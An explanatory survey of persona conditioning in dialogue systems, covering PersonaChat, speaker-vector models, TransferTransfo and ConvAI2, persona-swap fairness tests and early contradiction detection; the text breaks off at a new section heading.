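# Persona conditioning in dialogue systems: consistency and fair treatment

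## What persona conditioning is and what would count as unfair

A dialogue model is a program that produces the next reply in a conversation. Some models write the reply word by word, while others pick the highest-scoring one from a stock of ready-made replies. Persona conditioning means giving the model a description of a person and making its replies depend on that description. The description may be of a character the model should speak as (a persona) or of the person it is talking to (a user profile). Researchers took up the method in the 2010s, largely because chatbots kept contradicting themselves. Since descriptions of people tend to mention gender, race, religion or class, the method also raises a question of fairness, namely whether a system becomes ruder, less competent or less helpful when only the group in the description changes.

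### The average speaker

A dialogue model learns from a large collection of human conversations. Training adjusts it so that the replies people actually gave become more probable. But thousands of different people gave those replies, and Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, the work that introduced the PersonaChat dataset, described the result as a model averaged over many speakers. If c is the conversation so far, r a possible reply and s a speaker, the model learns roughly

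p(r | c) = Σₛ p(s | c) · p(r | c, s)

which is each speaker's likely answer, weighted by how likely that speaker is to be the one talking.

Suppose 40% of the speakers own a dog and the rest have no pets. When asked about pets, the model then says "I have a dog" 40% of the time and "I have no pets" 60% of the time. If the question comes up again when the first answer is no longer in the text the model reads, the model samples a new answer independently. The two answers, each fine on its own, contradict each other with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

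Real models behaved similarly. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) asked their model "what is your job?" and it answered that it was a lawyer, but when they then asked "what do you do?" it answered that it was a doctor. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) described their own baseline as the consensus of 70,000 Twitter users. They pointed out that "I'm not pregnant" is an excellent consensus answer because almost anyone could give it. "I'm pregnant" works only if the speaker's other answers are consistent with it.

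A persona-conditioned model estimates p(r | c, P), the probability of a response r given the conversation context c and a persona description P. Speakers who don't match P should have less influence on this estimate. In PersonaChat, P is a handful of profile sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". *Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Chen, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) reports that other datasets use a list of attributes (age, location, gender) or a person's past comments. Of the 17 systems it reviews in detail, ten modelled the system's own persona, six modelled the user, and one did both.

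### Where personas turn up now

Most personas today are plain instructions. A company writes "Take the role of an elementary-school tutor" into the system prompt, the standing text placed before a conversation, or a user types something similar. Companion chatbots depend on a steady character more than most products do. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) follows a common distinction between this kind of role-playing and personalization, where the system adapts to the user's background or past behaviour. Assistants with memory build up a description of the user. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2024 OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, describes how ChatGPT can store a name that a user mentions and use it in later chats, and how the chatbot Pi asks every user for a first name.

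These descriptions affect how models carry out tasks as well as the character they play. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests in which a user had assigned a role, and ran each through eight recent models with and without the role. Adding the role reduced compliance with mechanically checkable instructions (a word count, a forbidden word, a fixed ending) by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. Scores for expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points in the four Qwen models and by about 8 in GPT-5.4, but barely changed in Claude Sonnet 4.6. A job title isn't a social group, so these results aren't evidence of unfairness.

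User profiles have a similar problem. According to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), the risks of profiles and memory include irrelevant personalization, a narrower range of information, and flattery of the user's existing beliefs.

### Coherence, consistency and two scores

A conversation is coherent when its replies fit what came before and fit one another. Persona consistency, one part of coherence, means that the speaker contradicts neither the persona nor their own earlier statements. A reply can be consistent with the persona without fitting the conversation, and vice versa. If a persona includes "I have a dog" and the user asks about the weather, "My dog is brown" agrees with the persona but is useless as a reply. With the same persona, "No, I have no pets" would fit a question about animals but contradict the persona.

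In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) separated contradictions of the persona from contradictions of something the speaker said earlier. They also counted two statements as contradictory if one person was unlikely to say both, even when both could be true. Examples include being a lawyer and being a doctor, or looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events in general.

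Papers use "coherence" and "consistency" differently, which matters when comparing results. Chen and colleagues use "coherence" only for fit with the conversation and "consistency" only for fit with the persona. The five-point coherence scale in *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) covers contradiction as well as relevance. A dialogue scores 2 if some remarks contradict the earlier conversation and 3 if some are merely unrelated to it. One of the checks in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares each line only with the same speaker's earlier lines, so a model that ignored its persona from the first line but never contradicted itself would pass.

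Much of the early work relied on two automatic scores that measure none of this directly. Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by the reply a person really gave. For a reply of N words it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ) )

where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th word, given everything before it. Take a three-word reply whose words got probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better. Without a persona, the word-by-word model that Zhang and colleagues tested on PersonaChat scored about 38.

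Hits@1 measures how often a model ranks the true reply to a conversation first among 20 candidates, where the other 19 are distractors taken from other conversations. Random guessing scores 0.05. If the other speaker asks about weekend plans, the true reply might be "Taking my dog to the lake" and one of the distractors "Skiing with my brother". Without a persona, the model has little basis for choosing between them. A profile sentence about a dog makes the true reply the clear choice.

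The same example shows the weakness. If the dog's owner had replied "Nothing much", the persona would have been no help, and a dog-related reply would have counted as an error even though it contradicted nothing. A model can also pick the dog reply here and deny having pets five turns later. Zhang and colleagues called automatic metrics "notoriously poor" for dialogue and also had people rate consistency from 1 to 5. Their example of a failure was "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets".

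### Three places for a social group

A conversation can involve a social group through the system's persona, the user's profile or the people under discussion. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) describes these as speaking *as*, speaking *to* and speaking *about* someone.

Three examples of stereotyping women show how the causes and remedies can differ. A digital assistant with a female persona may come across as subservient, an example used in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor et al., 2022). A system may suggest nursing to a user called Mary but medicine to a user called John who asks the same question. It may also call an unnamed nurse "she" when answering a question about that nurse. The second example is the only one in which the user risks getting worse career advice.

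Some direct evidence suggests that the three are distinct. Dinan and colleagues trained a program to detect a speaker's gender from text. It was right about 78% of the time, but only 47% of the time when they tested it on the gender of the person spoken about. This result concerns how gender shows up in language rather than harm, but it's a reason to be cautious about applying findings from one of the three to another. That caution matters because the evidence is uneven. Of the 17 tests of harmful text that Rauh and colleagues mapped, 14 covered harm to the people a text is about. Research on fairness in automated decisions has also tended to focus on people whom a system ranks or screens. Eloundou and colleagues argue that this misses the usual situation with a chatbot, since people probably use one to write their own résumé more often than to sift other people's.

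### Two kinds of harm

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, uses the standard division between representational and allocational harm. A system causes representational harm when it demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. It causes allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups.

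Worse service does not fit neatly into either representational or allocational harm. Blodgett and colleagues classify differences in performance as representational harm. Rauh and colleagues include services in their definition of allocational harm, and add a separate standard for performance, which should be "equal, or justifiably different, across groups". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) makes quality of service a third category. For a chatbot, allocational harm seems the most natural category, because the answer is what the user came for, and someone who gets a less accurate answer about a visa has received less of it.

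Researchers have measured the two kinds of harm very unevenly. Thirty of the 146 papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique that addressed it. Two years later, Rauh and colleagues found no test that directly measured an unequal distribution of resources or opportunities. Researchers usually measure a gap in accuracy or tone and must infer whether it leads to a lost job or a refused loan.

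Some harm also shows up only across a large sample of replies. "He was a doctor" is harmless in a single reply, but a system that makes nearly every doctor a man is harmful.

### Changing only the persona

*Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems* (Sheng, Arnold et al., 2021), the first large study of the subject, proposed a test that keeps the model and prompts the same, changes only the demographic persona ("I am a woman", "I am a man"), and counts the harmful replies. A system is fair if the difference between personas is negligible, and has a persona bias if changing the persona alone produces more harm.

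Judging whether a difference between personas is "negligible" requires comparing it with the differences chance alone could produce. For example, if 90% of replies are judged harmless under one persona and 84% under another, the gap is 6 points. With 1,000 replies per persona, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that size. With only 50 replies per persona, the standard error is nearly 7 points, and chance could easily produce it.

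The test covers only harmful differences, so a model speaking as a grandmother can mention her grandchildren without failing. Because the test only compares personas, a system that insulted people equally under every persona would pass, so evaluations need to report the level of harm as well as the gap. Swapping labels can also change how natural a sentence sounds. Rauh and colleagues point out that English speakers tend to mention a minority identity and leave the majority one unsaid, so "I am a straight person" sounds odder than "I am a gay person", and that oddness may affect a model's response.

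Researchers can do a similar swap for users by sending the same request under two names and comparing the answers. Eloundou and colleagues could do this cleanly only for the first message of a stored chat, because a different first answer might have led the user to write a different next message.

### Differences people want

Identical treatment can't be the only standard of fairness, because some questions have different right answers for different groups. The compulsory military draft in the United States has applied only to men. An employer there who bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives both examples. It reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rested on treating every group the same.

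Their own test has 1,000 questions where group membership matters and 1,000 where it doesn't in each of eight subject areas. The first score is the share of questions where membership matters on which the model picks the right group. The second score checks whether the model differentiates too readily. It counts all the times the model singled out a group, across both kinds of question, and measures how often it was correct to do so. A model that always answers "both the same" gets zero on the first score, even if it looks fair elsewhere.

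Such scores may understate models' ability to recognize relevant differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, had ten models decide whether group membership mattered to a question before answering it. Splitting the task this way gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. They attribute this to models falling back on equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to do both at once.

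A request from the user can also justify a difference. A student who says she is Black and wants that taken into account may welcome historically Black colleges in a list of universities. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) compared this with a student who only mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities. The second student has not asked for tailored suggestions, and the system may have guessed wrong about her. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) accept tailoring only when the user explicitly asks for it. They note that some existing tests of voice assistants reward tailoring to the speaker's gender when nobody asked for it, so the same behaviour can raise a system's score on one test and lower it on another.

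Requiring an explicit request is a clear rule, though probably stricter than some users would choose. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) asked 491 people in the United States about suggested replies to messages. Some wanted replies that respected cultural differences or matched the sender's way of writing. Others thought adaptation unnecessary, found it "creepy", or didn't trust a system to guess right. On adapting to dialect, similar shares said "always" and "never". The 14 respondents who spoke African American English themselves favoured adaptation more than the rest did. That is a tiny sample, but people who already get suitable replies have little reason to ask for a change.

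Names are a hard case because users have usually supplied them for some other purpose. Eloundou and colleagues note that a name is an unreliable guide to anyone's gender or race, but that tailoring replies to it might still help users on average. They concentrated on differences that are much harder to defend, such as a less accurate answer for one group or a reply that perpetuates a harmful stereotype.

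## Giving the model a written profile, and how much consistency it gained

In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, an early example of persona conditioning, Li and colleagues had the model learn a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each speaker from that speaker's past replies, without a written description. Written profiles followed two years later with PersonaChat, and most personas today are text. Both methods made people's real replies easier to predict. It's less clear that they made chatbots much more consistent, because the gains were small in the early tests where people judged consistency.

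### One vector per speaker

Li and colleagues started from a sequence-to-sequence (Seq2Seq) model. Its encoder reads the incoming message and condenses it into a vector, and its decoder then writes the reply one word at a time. An ordinary decoder works out its next internal state from its previous state and the latest word. Li and colleagues added the speaker's vector as a third input:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, eₜ, vᵢ)

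Here hₜ is the decoder's state at word t, eₜ is the vector for the latest word, and vᵢ is the vector for speaker i. The function f is an LSTM, then a standard network for sequences. Because the decoder receives vᵢ at every word, vᵢ can affect the last word of a reply as directly as the first.

The training data came from 74,003 Twitter users who often replied to people, and contained about 25 million three-message snippets. It had no labels for the users' ages or countries. Training adjusted a user's vector whenever the model predicted that user's words badly, so users who replied in similar ways ended up with similar vectors. This lets the model generate plausible answers to questions a user never answered. If one British-sounding user answered "in the UK" when someone asked where she lived, the same answer becomes more likely for a second British-sounding user who was never asked.

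People also talk differently to different people. In the sitcom *Friends*, Ross doesn't talk to his sister Monica the way he talks to Rachel, his on-and-off girlfriend. Li and colleagues therefore built a speaker-addressee model, which replaces vᵢ with a mixture of the speaker's vector and the listener's:

Vᵢⱼ = tanh(W₁vᵢ + W₂vⱼ)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ are learned, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues trained the model on the lines of 13 characters from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. When Emily asked "Do you love me?", the model often put Emily's name in the answer. But adding the listener's vector barely changed perplexity, which was 27.3 with no speaker information, 25.4 with the speaker's vector and 25.0 with both vectors. Li and colleagues suspected that the scripts were too small a dataset to show how pairs of characters interact.

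The paper's introduction reports gains of up to 20% in BLEU and 12% in perplexity. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a generated reply shares with the real one. In the detailed results, the largest gains are 21.7% for BLEU and 10.6% for perplexity (from 47.2 to 42.2 on Twitter). The BLEU gain is small in absolute terms, from 0.92 to 1.12 on a scale that runs to 100. Low scores are normal for this task because a tweet has many good replies and each generated reply was compared with only one of them.

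Neither score measures consistency, so Li and colleagues also used human judges. They wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers ought to agree, such as "What country do you live in?" and "What city do you live in?". The model answered each pair as 20 randomly chosen speakers, which gave 480 pairs of answers. Five judges compared each pair of answers with those of a baseline that had no speaker vectors. Leaving out ties, they found the speaker model more consistent in 56.7% of cases. The standard error would be about 2.3 points if none of the 480 comparisons had been a tie, and ties make it larger. The advantage is probably real but modest. The speaker model was plainly more consistent in only 6.1% of cases, and the baseline in 1.6%.

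Even with speaker vectors, the model also contradicted itself in obvious ways. When responding as one user, it gave its location as Jakarta and as Indonesia, which is consistent, but it gave its college subject as business and then as psychology. Li and colleagues described their gains as "not spectacular".

A learned vector also has practical drawbacks. It exists only for speakers who have already said a lot, and a developer can't read it to see what it contains or write one for a new character. Li and colleagues said their ultimate goal was a model that could take the profile of someone new and talk like that person.

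### PersonaChat

Zhang and colleagues wrote the profile in ordinary sentences. One advantage is that most users could edit such a persona themselves, as *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents* (2018) points out.

Crowdworkers created the PersonaChat dataset in three rounds. In the first, they wrote 1,155 personas, each with at least five profile sentences of no more than 15 words. One persona describes an introverted writer of romance novels who lives on a faraway island and has two cats. Zhang and colleagues set aside 100 personas for validation and 100 for testing, so they could test models on characters that were not in the training data.

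In the second round, other workers rewrote every persona without reusing its main words, to keep programs from relying on word matching. If a persona includes "My father worked for Ford" and the speaker later mentions Ford, a program can connect the two by matching the word, without understanding the sentence. Workers could rewrite that line as "My dad worked in the car industry" but not as "My dad was employed by Ford". Rewrites could also be more general or more specific than the original, so "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan".

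In the third round, Zhang and colleagues paired workers at random, gave each an original persona that the other couldn't see, and asked them to chat naturally and get to know each other. This produced 10,907 dialogues of about 15 messages each. Workers in an early trial talked about themselves too much, so Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them. The software also rejected messages that copied a profile sentence, but it checked only for matching strings.

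These conversations are between strangers who are acting, and each has a few minutes to bring up the facts on a card. That makes the data convenient for studying personas, but real users don't usually work through a list of their own traits. *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents* similarly argues that neither the dialogues nor the personas fully represent how people talk to bots.

### Finding the relevant profile sentence

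The simplest way to use a profile is to add its words to those of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues did this with two of their ranking models, which choose a reply from a set of existing ones. The drawback is that the model then cannot distinguish the profile's words from the conversation's.

Their profile memory network keeps them apart. It represents the conversation as a vector q and each profile sentence as a vector pᵢ. It then compares q with every pᵢ, turns the similarities into weights, and adds the weighted profile sentences to q:

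q⁺ = q + Σᵢ sᵢpᵢ, where sᵢ = softmax(sim(q, pᵢ))

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the other speaker asks the novelist, "Do you have any pets?", and the similarities with three of her profile sentences are as follows:

| Profile sentence | Similarity | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
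| I have two cats | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.73 |
| I live on a faraway island | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16 |
| I write romance novels | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11 |

The new vector is q⁺ = q + 0.73p₁ + 0.16p₂ + 0.11p₃, which is closer to the sentence about cats than q was. The model ranks the candidate replies by similarity to q⁺, so those that mention cats move up the list. The similarities here are illustrative. Zhang and colleagues used cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1, so the weights in their model were more even. Halving all three similarities would give weights of about 0.54, 0.25 and 0.21.

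The key-value version by Zhang and colleagues adds a second lookup. After computing q⁺, it searches the training data for conversations that resemble the current one, blends the replies people gave in them into q⁺⁺, and uses q⁺⁺ to rank the candidate replies. Training this version directly would have been very slow, so they trained the simpler network and reused its weights.

Two other models in the study write replies word by word. The first, a Seq2Seq model, takes the profile followed by the conversation as its input. The second, a generative profile memory network, stores each profile sentence separately and reweighs them before writing each word.

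### Better predictions, mostly from shared words

Zhang and colleagues tested each model with no persona, with the speaker's original persona and with the rewritten one. The main results were as follows (lower perplexity is better):

| Model | Score | No persona | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, profile placed in front | perplexity | 38.08 | 40.53 | 40.65 |
| Generative profile memory | perplexity | 38.08 | 34.54 | 38.21 |
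| Word-matching baseline | hits@1 | 0.214 | 0.410 | 0.207 |
| Profile memory (ranking) | hits@1 | 0.318 | 0.509 | 0.354 |
| Key-value profile memory | hits@1 | 0.349 | 0.511 | 0.351 |

How a model takes in the profile matters. Profile memory reduced perplexity by about 9%, while placing the same sentences before the conversation raised it by about 6%. Placing them there probably hurt because the Seq2Seq encoder has to compress everything it reads into one final state before the decoder starts writing, and the profile, which it reads first, is the most likely to be lost.

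With original personas, the key-value model picked the true reply about half the time, up from about a third without a persona. With rewritten personas, that gain fell from 0.162 to 0.002. The word-matching baseline did slightly worse with a rewritten persona than with none. Only the profile memory model kept a noticeable part of its gain, 0.036 out of 0.191.

Most of the improvement in 2018 depended on words shared by the persona and the true reply. A model that connects "cats" with "cats" but not with "I'm an animal lover" has learned little about the person described. The rewritten personas are a harsh test, though, because some of them contain less information. "I just got my nails done" became "I love to pamper myself on a regular basis", and nobody could predict from the second sentence that the speaker would mention her nails. Some of the drop would therefore have occurred even with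 a model that understood every word.

Scores also depended on the training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained the profile memory model on original personas, it scored 0.302 with rewritten ones, worse than with no persona. Training on rewritten personas raised that to 0.354. It also raised the score with original personas from 0.473 to 0.509, probably because the model could no longer rely on matching words.

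Later models depended much less on shared words. *Partner Matters!* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used BERT, which had already been trained on large amounts of general text. Its hits@1 was 0.707 with no persona, 0.843 with the original persona and 0.794 with the rewritten one, so the rewritten persona gave nearly two-thirds of the original's gain. These are the best of four runs, and typical results would be a little lower. Even so, the failure with rewritten personas seems to have been mainly a weakness of the 2018 models.

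Gu and colleagues also tested BERT without the conversation, giving it only the speaker's persona and the 20 candidate replies. It still picked the true reply 50.6% of the time, about as often as the best 2018 model given both the persona and the conversation. This raises doubts about the hits@1 score, because the true reply in PersonaChat is often the one that sounds most like the profile, and a model can score well just by finding it.

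### The partner's persona

The same methods can condition a model on the person it is talking to, but in PersonaChat this helped little. The key-value model's hits@1 was 0.349 with no persona, 0.291 with its partner's persona, 0.511 with its own, and 0.467 with both. The partner's persona did improve the generative profile memory model, lowering perplexity from 38.08 to 36.42, though the model's own persona helped more. With BERT, Gu and colleagues found that the partner's persona added about one percentage point at most.

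Zhang and colleagues attribute the small effect of the other person's profile to the dataset. Most of the workers talked about their own interests, so the other person's profile was little help in predicting what a worker would say next. They expected the result to change if workers were told to talk about the other person. The PersonaChat result therefore doesn't show that user profiles have little effect on today's assistants, which often help with the user's own affairs.

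A further experiment suggests that the key-value model responded less to its partner when it had a persona of its own. Zhang and colleagues used a simple word-matching program to identify the human partner's persona from the model's messages alone, which is possible only if the model responds to what its partner brings up. The program's error rate was 11% when the model had no persona and 25% when it had one, compared with about 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the model talked less about itself when it had no persona.

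### What people noticed

For the main human test, crowdworkers chatted with a model and then rated it. They did not know that they were talking to a program. Each model had 100 conversations. For the key-value model, the results with and without a persona were:

| Measure | Without persona | With persona | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (1 to 5) | 3.36 | 3.44 | +0.08 | 0.4 |
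| Persona detection (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.81 | +0.22 | 3.5 |
| Engagingness (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.50 | −0.38 | 2.5 |
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.97 | +0.16 | 1.1 |

The last column follows from the standard deviations that Zhang and colleagues reported. For consistency these were 1.37 without a persona and 1.30 with one, so the standard error of the difference is

√(1.37²/100 + 1.30²/100) ≈ 0.19

A gain of 0.08 is less than half a standard error, and chance alone would often produce a difference at least as large. The study was too small to show whether the gain was real. Ratings varied so much that only a gain of about 0.38 or more would have reached two standard errors. Detecting a true gain of 0.08 would have taken about 2,200 conversations per model. The generative model's gain was 0.16, from 2.98 to 3.14, or about 0.8 of a standard error. The average of the two gains is also less than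 one standard error.

In the persona detection test, the worker saw two profiles at the end of the chat and guessed which one belonged to the other speaker. The model's detection scores were high, but they don't show that it was consistent, because a single remark about cats can be enough to identify the right profile.

In one of the paper's sample conversations, the key-value model contradicted its persona, the novelist with two cats. Its partner said he had just been playing soccer and asked what the model had been up to. The model began its reply with "I do not have pets" and went on to talk about writing. This probably happened because the vectors capture a sentence's topic better than whether it affirms or denies something. Adding a sentence about cats to q⁺ would then favour replies about pets in general, including ones that deny having any. Contradictions like this led researchers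 to work on detecting and penalising them directly.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that annotators scored models with personas as more consistent, "although not more engaging". Average consistency scores were higher with personas, but the gain can't be distinguished from zero. They acknowledged elsewhere in the paper that variation between raters obscured the differences between models. "Not more engaging" understates the result for the key-value model, which people found less engaging with a persona than without one. Engagingness hardly changed for the generative model.

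The training data had a much larger effect on consistency than the persona did. Without a persona, a key-value model trained on film subtitles scored 2.06 for consistency and one trained on PersonaChat scored 3.36, a gap of almost seven standard errors. The reason may simply be that PersonaChat consists of sensible small talk between two people, while a subtitle file doesn't mark who is speaking. Human speakers scored 4.36, and giving the model a persona closed very little of the remaining gap.

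### Pretrained transformers and ConvAI2

A thousand or so personas is not much to learn from, so *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents* used simple rules to extract over 5 million from Reddit, covering more than 700 million conversations. Models with access to these personas again predicted replies better than models without them. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, pretraining on the Reddit data and then training further on PersonaChat gave a hits@1 of 0.607 with rewritten personas, compared with 0.354 for the best 2018 baseline.

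The other response, which proved more influential, was to start with a model that had already learned English from general text. *TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019) took a 12-layer transformer trained on about 7,000 unpublished books and trained it further on PersonaChat. A transformer can access every earlier word directly, so it doesn't have to compress the profile into a single state. This probably explains why placing the profile before the conversation worked well, when it had failed with Seq2Seq in 2018.

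The input to TransferTransfo is one long sequence, made up of the speaker's profile sentences, the last three to five messages and the reply. The model represents each word as the sum of three vectors:

- one for the word itself
- one for its position in the sequence
- one that marks it as part of the profile, the first speaker's messages or the second speaker's messages.

The third vector addresses the old problem of confusing the profile with the conversation. Wolf and colleagues also described reusing the same position vectors for every profile sentence, so that the order of the sentences makes no difference. For example, it doesn't matter whether the profile mentions being a vegetarian or liking swimming first.

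Training had two objectives. The first was to predict each next word of the real reply. The second was to pick out the real reply from a handful that included between two and six random distractors, using a small classifier on top of the transformer. Wolf and colleagues gave the first objective twice the weight of the second:

L = 2 · L(next word) + L(real reply)

The classifier also helped when the model wrote its own replies. The model generated several candidates and ranked them by combining each one's probability with its classifier score. When Wolf and colleagues gave the classifier score more weight, the replies kept more closely to the persona but became less varied.

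Hugging Face entered TransferTransfo in ConvAI2, a competition held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. In *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) report that the organisers tested 23 entries on 100 personas the teams had never seen. TransferTransfo came first on every automatic measure, with a perplexity of 16.28 and a hits@1 of 80.7%. The next best scores were 29.01 and 65.9%. It also did best among the ranking models when the personas were rewritten, while the key-value baseline got much worse.

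Wolf and colleagues warned that the low perplexity may be partly due to stock greetings at the start of each dialogue and to people copying from their profiles. They also compared TransferTransfo with older systems, not with a version of itself without a persona, so the scores show how much pretraining helped but don't isolate the profile's contribution. Gu and colleagues' experiment with BERT does isolate it. Adding the original persona raised hits@1 by about 14 percentage points, from 70.7% without a persona.

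Human judges ranked the entries differently. Six of the leading teams advanced to a round in which crowdworkers chatted with each model and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 4. Each model received 100 ratings.

| Entry | Hits@1 | Enjoyment | Persona detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | 17.1% | 3.11 | 0.90 |
| Hugging Face (TransferTransfo) | 80.7% | 2.68 | 0.98 |
| Little Baby | 64.8% | 2.44 | 0.79 |
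| Mohd Shadab Alam | 13.8% | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| Happy Minions | – | 1.92 | 0.46 |
| ADAPT Centre | – | 1.60 | 0.93 |
| Key-value baseline | 55.2% | 2.44 | 0.76 |
| Human | – | 3.48 | 0.96 |

Lost in Conversation won the grand prize despite a poor hits@1 score. Persona detection didn't predict enjoyment either. People could identify the persona of ADAPT Centre's model 93% of the time, but they enjoyed talking to that model least. The organisers often saw models repeat their profile sentences almost word for word, which makes conversations dull even though it helps people identify the persona.

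The automatic scores had other weaknesses. F1, for example, measured the word overlap between the generated reply and the real one. The organisers found that a program could beat every entry on F1 by always replying "i am you to do and your is like".

The organisers suspected that Hugging Face had lost because its model asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, the model began a reply with a question word 107 times, compared with 12 times for human speakers. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) gives some reason to doubt this explanation. It reports a similar test of 28 versions of a much simpler model, in which the researchers controlled how often the model asked questions. People found it most engaging when about 66% of its replies contained a question, although only 29% of the human messages in the dataset did. Even when nearly every reply contained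 one, only 12% of people said it asked too many. Perhaps Hugging Face's questions were a problem because they ignored what the other person had said, a possibility the organisers also mentioned.

See and colleagues' results also show that much of what makes a conversation good has nothing to do with the persona. All 28 versions of their model had a persona, but their engagingness varied. The plain baseline scored 2.35. Preventing repetition raised that to 2.89, and adding control over questions raised it to 3.07, about level with the winner of ConvAI2, which was trained on roughly 12 times as much text. Another baseline always chose the likeliest next word. People could identify its persona (it had a detection score of 0.87), but it kept repeating itself and scored only 2.31 for engagingness.

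The ConvAI2 judges answered only two questions, one about enjoyment and one about which persona the model had. So the largest public contest for persona-conditioned models did not score consistency, which personas were meant to improve. The organisers read the transcripts and found that even the best models contradicted themselves within a few turns. One model's stated job changed from snowboard instructor to food company employee. The organisers thought such contradictions had probably lowered the ratings, because even an occasional one is jarring.

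### Personas in the system prompt

Today's large language models can follow a description they have never trained on, so a chatbot's persona can go in the system prompt. *AI YOU Town* (2026), which describes a social platform built on digital twins of its users, calls this the dominant method of persona conditioning. The method needs no extra training and can create a new character for each user on the spot. It achieves much of what Li and colleagues hoped for in 2016, at least for people who can be described in words.

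Researchers also still train models on persona data. In *Score Before You Speak*, Saggar, Darling and colleagues (2025) trained models on replies of varying quality, each labelled with a score, then used what the models had learned about quality to generate new replies. They tested the method on PersonaChat and the ConvAI2 data, seven years after the ConvAI2 competition, and it improved results for both smaller models and models with billions of parameters.

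Shin, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, put PersonaChat profiles into the prompts of four models: GPT-4.1 and small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek. All four models were more than a year old by then, so newer ones may behave differently. One measure was the C score, which uses a program to judge whether a reply entails or contradicts each sentence in the profile. The reply gains a point for each sentence it entails and loses a point for each one it contradicts.

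When the other speaker had brought up a topic that the profile covered, the full profile raised the average C score from 0.07 to 0.87. The score rises whenever a model works another profile sentence into its reply, so it may overstate the apparent improvement in consistency, which is far larger than any from 2018. When the profile did not cover the topic, the full profile raised the score slightly more, from 0.11 to 0.92. For example, a sensible reply to a question about the weather would score 0, while a reply that mentioned two cats and a romance novel from the profile would score 2.

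Shin and colleagues found that the models did tend to mention irrelevant details about the character. In one example, someone asks about knitting, the character's favourite hobby, and Llama 3.1 mentions a tattoo in its reply. On a measure of such overuse that runs from 0 to 1, the four models averaged 0.60 with no profile and 0.90 with the full one when the topic was unrelated to the profile. The score without a profile isn't zero because earlier messages in the conversation also reveal facts about the character. The replies came no closer to what people had really said. Their score on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, went from 0.097 to 0.091.

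Shin and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to satisfy every condition in a prompt, and so treat a profile as a list of instructions. Their remedy changes the model's internal activity and leaves the prompt alone. They ran each prompt twice, once with the full profile and once with only the sentences relevant to the current topic, and recorded the activity in one layer of the network at the last word of the prompt. The average difference, o, represents the push towards using everything. They then subtracted a multiple of it while the model was writing:

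â = a − λo

Here, a is the layer's normal activity and λ sets the strength of the correction. For Llama 3.1 on PersonaChat, overuse fell from 0.92 to 0.74. Human judges compared 50 pairs of replies and thought the corrected reply used the persona more appropriately in 76% of pairs and fitted the conversation better in 68%. Those figures are about 3.7 and 2.5 standard errors above an even split.

It's hard to find an automatic score that agrees with people. Shin and colleagues had people rate how appropriately 500 replies used the persona, and the C score had almost no correlation with their ratings (0.03). A new score designed for the purpose had a correlation of only 0.09. People don't agree much with one another either. When three people rated each of another 100 replies, their agreement was 0.155, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

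## Detecting and penalising contradictions of the persona

A persona makes replies that match it more likely, but ordinary training does little to make replies that contradict it less likely, so a model whose profile mentioned two cats could deny having pets. In 2018 researchers began to treat contradictions as errors in their own right. They trained classifiers to detect contradictions and used them to filter a model's replies or change how it learned. In tests built around contradictions, these methods removed most of them, but the gains were smaller in free conversation. A model can also keep its contradiction rate low by ignoring its persona.

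### Why ordinary training allows contradictions

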